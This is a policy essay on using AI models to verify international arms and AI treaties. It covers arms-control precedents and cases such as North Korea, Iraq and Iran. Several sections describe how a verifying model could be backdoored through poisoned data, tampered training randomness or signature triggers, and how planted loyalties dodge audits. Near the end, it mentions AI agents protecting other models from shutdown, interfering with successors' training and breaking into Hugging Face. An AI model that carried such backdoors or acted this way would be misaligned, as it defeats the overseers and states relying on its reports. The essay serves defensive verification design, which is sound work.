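Some treaties make concealment itself a violation, so no one has to prove what was hidden. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and finds 7 bans on concealment and 10 on interfering with national technical means, all in bilateral agreements. A multilateral AI agreement with such a rule would be new.

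START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, banned "concealment measures that impede verification by NTM" (national technical means), according to a State Department summary in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. The later New START treaty kept a similar rule.

It is unclear whether a pattern that fools an algorithm would break such a rule. The accused state could argue that it concealed nothing, since the satellite took a clear picture and any person could see the building in it. It could also argue that it was not responsible for the other side's choice of software, especially if that software was secret. The monitoring state could reply that the rule covers anything that impedes verification, and that nobody can check thousands of images a day without software. The monitoring state's argument seems stronger if the accused state designed the pattern to fool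 the software, but that intent would be hard to prove. The monitoring state could show that its detector missed the painted roof but found the same roof with a plain design, although it would have to reveal the detector.

Breaking into a government's satellite network to alter images would be much more clearly interference. It is less certain that tampering with commercial images would count, because a private company's satellite may not be a *national* technical means.

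A new treaty could ban markings meant to mislead automated analysis and let either side demand the removal of any marking the other can't explain. It could also extend the ban on interference to commercial images that both sides have agreed to use. Planted documents would still be hard to cover, because the accuser would first have to prove which government was behind an anonymous account.

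## Who builds the verifying model, and how each side could trust it

A state that supplies the verifying model could train it to overlook that state's violations, and so might not need to disguise sites or forge data. No known test can prove that a large model is free of such hidden behavior, and in a recent experiment auditors mostly missed a loyalty that researchers had planted. Rival states would therefore do better to divide control over the model than to rely on inspecting it once it is finished.

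### Points of control

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular pattern on a roof. There are also other ways to influence a verifier.

| Point of control | What its holder could do | Partial check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant examples that teach the model to overlook certain sites | Both sides keep and search the full data |
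| Random numbers used in training | Hide a backdoor without touching the data | Both sides generate the numbers together |
| Weights | Swap in another model after the inspection | Compare hashes before each use |
| Hardware | Change the output or copy secret data | Attestation, if both sides trust the chip |
| Updates | Add a backdoor to a later version | Inspect every version again |
| Question | Ask only about activities that the other side carries out | Specify the questions in the treaty |
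| Threshold | Make accusations more or less likely | Specify the threshold in the treaty |

A state with something to hide could abuse the threshold without any technical skill. It could propose a higher threshold and truthfully say that this reduces false alarms, knowing that it also makes violations easier to miss.

The training data is the part of a verifying model that outsiders can most easily reach. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a training set contained 100 million documents, a random sample of 100,000 would have only a 22% chance of including any of the 250. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass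 the model's safeguards. A third country could try to compromise a verifier in the same way, even if the two rivals who built it had acted in good faith.

Insiders can study the developer's filters before planting text, while outsiders can't control whether their text gets through. Filtering can fail even against a known attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe one in which an AI judge could not remove the poisoned examples, although researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

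They worry less about crude changes to finished weights, because these changes visibly degrade the model. They worry more that an adversary could train a poisoned model separately and swap it in, so they recommend signing every saved version. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the model since its builder signed it, but a dishonest builder would sign a poisoned model too.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

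*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient program can detect, given standard assumptions in cryptography. Its two methods defeat auditors with different levels of access.

A supplier can build a backdoor into any model by adding a check for a digital signature hidden in tiny changes to the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original model would. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, which is practically impossible without the secret key. But an auditor who can read the model's code might find the check, so the proof that the backdoor is undetectable doesn't cover a model that both sides can inspect.

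The other method works even against an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has proved whether the method can work for a large language model.

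Goldwasser and colleagues also examined ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Training the model a little further may not help, because a supplier can build the signature check to survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can destroy the trigger, but the auditor has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

The two states could instead generate the random numbers for training themselves. Each would choose a number and publish its hash, and neither would reveal its number until both hashes were public. They would then combine the two numbers, and the result would be random as long as at least one side had chosen its number at random. The supplier would still have to prove that it had used the result and followed the agreed program, and producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The method also works only if the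 training follows a standard procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case, in which the supplier contributes expertise as well as computers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a newer paper, shows a limit on data poisoning when the attacker can influence training only through the labels on examples. Training a model to react to a trigger is a way of learning the rule that defines the trigger, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's backdoor errs on at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, the defender can obtain a copy of the rule with an error rate of at most 5%. The attacker therefore cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for this defender to learn.

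Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with a simple key, but neither did better than chance with a key designed to make the rule unlearnable.

The result is less reassuring for treaty inspectors, who may have no examples of the trigger to start with. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover tampering with weights or random numbers. The result would be most useful after a scandal, when investigators already had images that the model had misread and wanted to know what else it would overlook.

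### An experiment with planted loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to favor a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not meant to.

They then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty through conversation, with 30 attempts for each method and model. When the auditor did not know whom the loyalty favored, every attempt failed, even if the auditor knew what circumstances triggered it. When the auditor knew whom it favored, the best method succeeded in up to 17% of attempts.

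Under a treaty, the likely beneficiary is obviously the state that supplied the model, and auditors could try many times. But the loyalty was harder to expose in models trained on data that was mostly ordinary conversations. An auditor who knew the beneficiary failed to expose it in 150 attempts on the model with the smallest share of poisoned data, about 3%. All three models trained on diluted data still showed the loyalty in more than half of the triggering conversations.

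Searching the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 random transcripts from each training set, and its highest ratings identified poisoned examples, though less precisely when these were rare. If 3% of the transcripts are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains about three of them, but if an attacker had planted 250 documents among 100 million, the sample would almost certainly contain none. Access to the training data may still be more useful to an inspector than a chat with the finished model, provided the supplier hands over the real data.

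Even if auditors find a backdoor, they may fail to remove it. Earlier work that Lamerton and Roger summarize found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model against attacks can hide a backdoor instead of eliminating it.

Banerjee and Aarne consider a steady bias easier to detect than a backdoor because it shows up in ordinary tests. Inspectors could look for bias by giving a verifier the same evidence under different country names. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model that schemes for its owner without needing a trigger the most severe long-term threat, but they judge that current models lack the ability. A simpler backdoor that changes "not compliant" to "compliant" would be enough to cheat on a treaty.

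### When each side brings its own model

Suppose the accuser and the accused state each run an honest model on the same evidence. Each model flags 90% of violations and 5% of compliant cases, and their errors are independent. If an accusation requires flags from both models, 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of violations and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of compliant cases lead to accusations. If one flag is enough, 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 99% of violations and 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of compliant cases do.

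The table shows what happens when one or both states rig their models. The last column adds an unrigged third model with the same error rates, supplied by a neutral body. Each cell gives the share of violations flagged, then the share of compliant cases flagged.

| | Both must flag | One flag is enough | Two of three must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states' models are honest | 81% / 0.25% | 99% / 9.75% | 97.2% / 0.7% |
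| Accused state's model never flags its owner | 0% / 0% | 90% / 5% | 81% / 0.25% |
| Accuser's model always flags | 90% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 9.75% |
| Both states' models are rigged | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 5% |

If each side supplies a model and both models must flag a case, a violator can block every accusation by rigging its own model. Accepting a flag from either model would instead let a side use a rigged model to accuse the other of anything. Adding a neutral third model and deciding by majority vote would let the neutral model break the tie when the two rigged models disagree. But the neutral model would then be the most valuable one to corrupt, since a side that controlled both it and its own model would control the outcome.

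A flag could also lead to human review instead of an accusation. If people examined every case that either model flagged, the accuser's model would still send 90% of violations to the reviewers, even if the violator had rigged its own model. An accuser's model that flagged everything would waste the reviewers' time, but its flags alone would not establish a violation.

States could quickly expose a model that flags every case as a violation by testing it on cases that both sides know to be compliant. A model with a backdoor is harder to catch because it can perform perfectly until an input contains the trigger.

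As with trade data, the two models' errors may not be independent, for example because both states trained their models on the same public images. If the models always made the same mistakes, either two-model rule would detect 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of compliant cases, the same as one model alone.

### Five ways to supply the model

| Arrangement | Main reason to trust it | What does not exist yet |
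|---|---|---|
| Each side runs its own model | Each state controls its own result | Equal access to the evidence and an agreed way to settle disagreements |
| Jointly trained model | Both sides control the data and random numbers | A data center both trust, and an affordable proof that a large training run followed the agreed steps |
| Open-weight model | Both sides can test the same weights | A method that can rule out backdoors in a large model |
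| Neutral body's model | Neither rival controls it | A body with the necessary staff and chips that all major powers accept |
| Human judgment with AI help | People can explain and defend a finding | Inspection rights for AI, and enough specialists |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart hope that designing an evaluation bot together would convince both states that the bot has no backdoor for leaking secrets. Work by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that joint design may not be enough if one side still controls the random numbers. Working together could also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says that research on confirming a system's known properties is unlikely to advance AI capabilities, but warns that some verification methods could uncover unknown properties and so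 strengthen a rival. A bot that discovers what a secret model can do would carry that risk.

An open-weight model avoids secret negotiations over its design, but the accused state can practice deceiving its own copy. Scher and Thiergart take the opposite approach with the cross-border filter described earlier. One state builds it and the other runs it, without seeing how it works or which requests it flags. This makes the filter harder to evade but prevents the state running it from searching it for a backdoor.

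Such a filter can miss most banned requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably require many of them. If it had an independent 1% chance of catching each banned request, it would have a better than 99.99% chance of catching at least one of 1,000. False alarms would be the larger problem. At a million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 alerts a day for people to check. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that checking them without leaking secrets may be difficult.

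A neutral body would resolve much of the conflict of interest, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that finding one all major powers would trust is extremely difficult. It proposes tamper-resistant devices on AI chips to fill that role, though states would then have to trust the devices' makers. Staffing is another obstacle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

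Human judgment with AI help is closest to current practice, since the IAEA does not let AI recommend safeguards conclusions. But whoever supplies the sorting software influences which cases the human reviewers see. Letting each side's model add cases to the review list would reduce that influence.

### Who has inspected whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden has collected data on 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the data to compare who carries out inspections. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty was responsible for 26% and an existing outside body for 21%.

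This pattern suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would probably start with each side running its own model. Both governments have experience with mutual inspection, or at least examples of it, and neither would have to accept the other's software. People from both sides could then examine the cases where the models disagreed.

A neutral body makes more sense for an agreement with many parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. International bodies also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which check suspected violations, but only 21% of all mechanisms. This sample is small, and the data cover what states agreed to, not how well it worked.

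States have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection. Small states would no longer have to accuse a powerful one, but whoever sets the threshold for triggering an inspection would gain power.

The historical pattern may not carry over to AI because far more states can train inspectors than can build a frontier model. Most companies that build the most capable models are in the United States and China. If each party to a global treaty had to supply a model, most would have to borrow one from a state they were supposed to be checking.

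States without frontier models could still help build a shared one. They could supply test cases, search the training data or contribute random numbers, since the combined result is random if even one contributor is honest. Many verification tasks need only a modest model. A small state could train a classifier to recognize fuel casks, for example, but it would struggle to build an agent that can draw out everything a frontier model can do.

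### Models trained to respect agreements

States could also design their own AI systems to comply with the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that follow their government's instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would reason about whether the treaty permits the action. If this worked, states might accept an agreement with fewer intrusive inspections.

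The proposal matters most where AI agents replace officials. An official may refuse an illegal order, tell a journalist about it or worry about being prosecuted later. An agent loyal only to its government would probably do none of this. It might even break a treaty without orders if it expected its government to benefit, and other states could not easily tell this from a violation the government had ordered.

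*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the proposal assumes an agent can judge whether its own actions are legal. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. The best of the seven models tested complied with EU law in about 55% of runs, and the worst in about 38%, even though the users' requests were harmless. Newer models may do better, and the test did not cover treaties or tasks with several steps.

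In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Putting a rule in a model's instructions did not ensure compliance, and pressure from managers or financial incentives caused many violations. Naming the penalty could backfire, because a model might weigh it against the benefits and break the rule anyway. Developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply, so another government could not rely on those descriptions.

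A state could also undermine the restriction on purpose, for example by training the model to ignore the treaty when it sees a password. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might spend more on removing the restriction than it spent on training the model, if it could do so secretly. To check for this, inspectors would probably have to rerun parts of the training and confirm that the state was using the same model, which requires much of the access that treaty-following agents were supposed to make unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the approach could take 1 to 100 years to develop, with a question mark after the upper figure.

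### A verifier with aims of its own

An AI verifier might also have goals that neither state intended. Banerjee and Aarne include such agents among the actors that could tamper with a model. An agent might interfere with its successor's training to pass its goals on. In their June 2026 paper, they judged that the models of the time probably could not do this but might soon be able to. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that agents can go far beyond their assigned task. Secretly reshaping a successor would be different, though, and probably harder.

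In the example with two models, every rule in the table would fail if the models shared aims. In the peer-preservation experiments described earlier, models acted to protect other models from shutdown. If the verifiers on both sides protected a banned model in the same way, both would report compliance, and each government would take the other's result as confirmation. Adding a third verifier with the same tendency would not expose the violation.

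Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a model capable enough for some verification tasks may not be trustworthy. States could limit the risk by using the simplest model that can do the job and having people recheck some cases without AI. Those people would have to be able to recognize a violation on their own.

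## Cases in which technical findings were used to allege a treaty violation

When a verifier reports a violation, the accused state will dispute it, and other governments have to decide whom to believe. No government appears to have accused another of breaking a treaty based only on a machine-learning model's output. In the closest cases, people interpreted satellite images and laboratory samples. This evidence exposed a real discrepancy in North Korea in 1993. At Kumchang-ri in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003, analysts saw real tunnels, trucks and bunkers but were wrong about their purpose.

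### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. IAEA inspectors took samples at its plant in Yongbyon, and laboratories worked out when the separation had taken place. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has formed since then works as a clock:

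years since separation = 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241).

A 5% ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, and a 16% ratio means about three years earlier. The samples gave several dates, which indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times.

The waste from these operations could have shown how much plutonium there was. American satellites had photographed two apparent waste stores near the plant, and North Korea had hidden at least one under earth and trees. On February 22, 1993, the IAEA showed the images to its 35-member Board of Governors. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile state.

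The Board asked for access anyway. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the Board found it in noncompliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the plutonium program but postponed access to the waste. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Outsiders never established how much plutonium it had made before 1992.

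The samples were the stronger evidence because they came from a plant that North Korea had opened to inspectors and because another laboratory could repeat the measurement. Inspectors mainly used the images to decide where to go next. When North Korea refused them access, the Board could treat the refusal itself as a breach without proving what the buildings contained.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

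In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a large excavation at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon, would house a reactor or a plant for separating plutonium. North Korea denied this and demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999, after months of talks and American promises of food aid, it agreed to admit a team from the United States.

A U.S. team that visited Kumchang-ri, North Korea, in May 1999 found an empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that the tunnels contained neither a plutonium production reactor nor a reprocessing plant and were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit a year later found no change.

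North Korea had time to remove equipment in the nine months between the first press reports and the visit, but it could hardly have changed the dimensions of the tunnels without visible work. The delay therefore weakened the inspection less than it would have at a laboratory. The case also shows that refusing access is weak evidence of guilt. North Korea resisted a visit to Kumchang-ri, where the Americans found nothing nuclear, much as it had resisted inspection of the waste sites.

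### The presentation on Iraq

Governments have sometimes used intelligence to win public support for a major decision. StratCom COE's *Intelligence and StratCom* cites Adlai Stevenson's 1962 disclosure of Soviet missile preparations in Cuba and US Secretary of State Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, which confirmed Stevenson's account. Powell had less direct evidence.

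On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite images of an ammunition depot at Taji and said that 4 of its 15 bunkers held chemical weapons. He called a special guard building and a decontamination truck "sure signs" of this. Iraq denied having any banned weapons. Nine days later Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, said that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the reported movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

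The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of chemical weapons. In 2005 a US presidential commission criticized analysts for treating a type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons when it also had ordinary uses. It added that activity may have seemed to increase because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

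A machine-learning system could easily repeat this second mistake. Suppose a tanker truck is visible at a depot on 5% of days. On average, 10 images a year would show it 0.5 times and 40 images would show it twice, so sightings would quadruple although nothing at the depot had changed. A fair report would give the number of images with and without the truck.

### The claim that Palantir's software accused Iran

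On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance, and Israel attacked the next day. Within two weeks, commentators claimed that software from the American company Palantir had produced the case against Iran. The Ron Paul Institute's *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025), a reprint of an article by Alastair Crooke, quotes a post in which the commentary outlet DD Geopolitics claims that Palantir's "Mosaic platform" shaped the agency's May 2025 report on Iran by inferring hostile intent from indirect signs.

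The post's figures match those in a much earlier Bloomberg story, *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018). Citing unnamed officials and IAEA documents, Bloomberg reported that Palantir had adapted its predictive-policing software for inspectors and that the tool was the analytical core of Mosaic. Palantir declined to comment. An IAEA spokesman said only that the agency's data-mining took place in "a secure environment" and within its legal framework.

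The IAEA describes Mosaic as a wider computer project that cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house professionals and produced more than 20 applications. Abazi and Coyne (2018) explain in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* that it replaced a 20-year-old mainframe system with custom-built software.

| Claim in the 2025 article | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Mosaic is a Palantir system | It was an IAEA project, and Bloomberg reported that Palantir supplied its core analysis tool |
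| It helped cast suspicion on over 60 Iranian sites | Bloomberg counted 60 unscheduled inspections, possibly with repeat visits, which the software helped to plan and justify |
| Grossi shared its outputs with Israel | Iran claimed that leaked documents showed this, but the article quotes none of them |
| Its data shaped the May 2025 report | The article cites no document or named witness |

Later writers repeated the central claim with varying confidence. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reported that Palantir had "apparently" played a role. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (March 2026) stated as fact that Palantir had informed the assessments that preceded the strikes. These articles add little independent support because they draw on the same 2018 reporting.

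The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that the Board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. The Board's published grounds do not mention software. The evidence came from samples, in which inspectors had found uranium particles at three of the locations. One was a warehouse in Turquzabad that Israel's prime minister named publicly in 2018, which led the agency to inspect it and take samples a few months later.

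At a press conference in New York on October 29, 2025, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, "vigorously" rejected an Iranian journalist's suggestion that an agency report had led to war, according to the UN (2025). He argued that the report contained "nothing fundamentally different" from what the agency had been reporting for years.

The UN's written account omits Grossi's answer about Palantir. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-generated summary that warns readers to check the video for mistakes, he denied that the IAEA blindly follows an AI platform's conclusions. He reportedly accepted that AI helps filter information but insisted that inspectors draw the conclusions. This matches the policy from the agency's January 2025 workshop.

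There is good evidence that the IAEA used Palantir's software in 2018, but no public evidence that the software produced the 2025 findings. It could still have influenced where inspectors looked. The agency could largely settle such disputes by keeping a log of which leads came from software and letting the accused state's representatives examine the relevant entries.

The accusation had political effects even without such evidence. ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* (2025) reports that Iranian lawmakers cited alleged secret data-sharing with Israel when they suspended cooperation with the IAEA. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* quotes Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, accusing the agency of "presenting false reports".

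### How the IAEA words satellite findings

The agency's reports of 2026 are much more cautious than Powell's presentation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes how analysts saw "regular vehicular activity" in commercial satellite images of the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Grossi told AP that Iran's stock of this uranium could be enough for up to 10 bombs if it decided to make them (*UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026).

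On February 6, 2026, the agency told Iran what it had seen and asked to inspect the relevant parts of the tunnels. Iran replied the same day by repeating its earlier refusal. The agency did not claim that Iran was moving the uranium. It wrote that without access it could not "confirm the nature and purpose" of activity at other bombed sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

Reporting that analysts have seen nothing requires the same caution. Grossi told the Board in early March, after new American and Israeli attacks, that the agency had "no indication" of damage to nuclear installations, according to Fine Day Radio's *UN nuclear agency disputes Iran's claims about strike on Natanz facility*. Satellite images then showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, which the agency observed on March 3. His statement may have been accurate when he made it, but it did not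 show that the buildings were intact.

Imagery worked better for confirming reported damage. Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab on March 27, and two days later the agency observed severe damage there. Analysts will usually agree that a roof has collapsed, but a picture of a truck outside a tunnel may not show whether it is carrying uranium or rubble.

Careful wording did not gain the inspectors access to Iran's damaged sites. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that provided for IAEA supervision. But KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, insisted that access to the sites would have to wait for a final agreement and practical steps to lift sanctions. Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções* (2026) reports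 that the Board had referred Iran to the Security Council by September. Grossi also mentioned signs of movement at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex the agency had never inspected, but he had no concrete information about the activity inside.

### Who decides on noncompliance

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. In June 2025, 19 Board members voted for the resolution on Iran, 3 voted against and 11 abstained.

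The IAEA Board of Governors does not always declare a state noncompliant after a serious finding. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of noncompliance. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were tiny, and its alliance with the United States probably also helped.

Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board report a state to the Security Council without finding that it diverted nuclear material, if the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board used this ground against Iran in 2025, alongside its finding of noncompliance. According to the Zambian Observer's *Iran lashes out at IAEA over missing uranium questions*, Gharibabadi has argued that the legal test is whether a state diverts material to military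 use. That is hard to reconcile with Article 19, under which a lack of access can be enough for a report.

The standard agreement sends many disputes to arbitration but excludes the Board's findings under Article 19. A state that believed faulty software had caused such a finding could protest to the Board and the Security Council, but could not seek arbitration under the agreement. States that want a way to challenge an AI system's output would have to write one into a new treaty.

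### Indirect evidence and grave charges in court

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so few arms control accusations are likely to reach it. Its judgments still provide a useful standard for drawing conclusions from indirect evidence.

In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not show who had laid them. In its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state without access to another's territory should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". But those inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

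The judges also sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to check at night whether lookouts could have noticed ships laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. It applied a stricter standard to Britain's suggestion that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, requiring "a degree of certainty" that the evidence did not reach.

The court confirmed this approach in 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. It held that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive". For the lesser charge of failing to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. By analogy, a model's output might partly meet the standard of proof for a claim that a state left a building out of its declaration, but fall much further short of the standard for a claim that the state was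 building a bomb there.

In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice treated with caution any material that was prepared specially for the case or came from a single source. A state that accused another based on its own model and its own images, analyzed after the dispute had begun, would face both objections.

Criminal trials over the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica provide a better precedent for overhead imagery. American aerial images of disturbed earth helped investigators locate mass graves, and the bodies then provided much stronger evidence. The United States had supplied the images on condition that prosecutors not discuss the technical methods behind them. The UN's Yugoslavia tribunal still accepted the images, alongside evidence from exhumations and witnesses. The output of a secret AI model would be harder to accept if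 it were the main evidence.

### What a model's output would need

These cases suggest four requirements for a machine-learning finding, starting with a **known error rate**. The accuser would need the false-alarm rate at the threshold it used, measured on similar sites, and not just an overall score from the developer. It would also have to disclose how many sites it searched, because a search of 10,000 sites is more likely to produce a false alarm than a search of ten.

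The accuser would also have to preserve the original images or sensor readings, a record of every change made to them, and the data that showed nothing unusual. Signed hashes would reveal any later changes to these files. In the Iraqi case, a complete record would have let Blix's inspectors check whether activity had increased or only the number of photographs had.

Another laboratory should be able to repeat the analysis, as one could with North Korea's plutonium samples. To repeat a model's analysis, the laboratory needs the exact version, settings and instructions. Some models give different answers to the same question, so the accuser should run the model many times and report every result. A finding that appears in 3 of 20 runs is much weaker than one that appears in all 20, though even agreement across all runs could mean that the model makes the same mistake every time.

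The accused state needs enough access to the model to contest its result, and a verdict without reasons doesn't provide that. With access, the state's experts could test the model on ordinary factories to see whether it flagged those too. But full access would help a cheating state learn to evade the model. The *Corfu Channel* case suggests a compromise in which experts chosen by a neutral body test the model and report to both sides. It also suggests that states shouldn't count on a court to force disclosure, because Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy and the judges drew no adverse conclusion from its refusal.

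In August 2025, a committee of the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence that a party offers at trial without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. A treaty inspectorate could use the same tests before including a model's output in a report.

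### A reason to inspect or proof of a violation

The accuracy required of a finding depends greatly on how it is used, as the opening section's example shows. The detector in that example flagged about 105 of 10,000 sites, including nearly all of the 5 covert ones. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If 5 of the 105 flagged sites were covert, 18 inspections chosen at random from the list would have a 62% chance of reaching at least one covert site, compared with about 0.9% for 18 chosen at random from all 10,000 sites.

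Using the same detector as proof would require far greater accuracy. For 99% of accusations to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 200,000. To show this rate with 95% confidence, developers would have to test the detector on about 600,000 compliant sites without a single false alarm, but the example country has fewer than 10,000. Independent evidence could lower the requirement, although the detector would then no longer be the only proof.

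Inspections prompted by a model still have drawbacks. When Israel produced files from an Iranian archive in 2018, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned in a Bloomberg report that even a little false information could set off unnecessary snap inspections and derail the nuclear agreement. A rival could plant such information. In the same report, Andreas Persbo, who then ran the verification group Vertic, warned that feeding false assumptions into predictive software could lead to "convincing yourself that shadows are real". A yearly quota of inspections would limit the harm and make the accuser choose its best leads.

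The stronger objection is that an alarm only works if it leads to an inspection. The IAEA's request to inspect the Isfahan tunnels failed, and a treaty that treats every refusal as a violation would punish states with legitimate military secrets as well as cheaters. Negotiators could reduce this problem with managed access, which lets the host cover unrelated equipment but requires it to answer the inspectors' specific question in another way. A state that rejected every such offer would give others much better grounds for suspicion than the original alarm did.

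For these reasons, machine-learning findings are much better suited to prompting inspections than to proving violations. The tunnels at Kumchang-ri were still there after nine months, but a developer could delete a banned AI model within minutes of learning about an alarm. An AI treaty would therefore have to require data centers to keep tamper-resistant records from the start, so that inspectors arriving weeks later still had evidence to examine.
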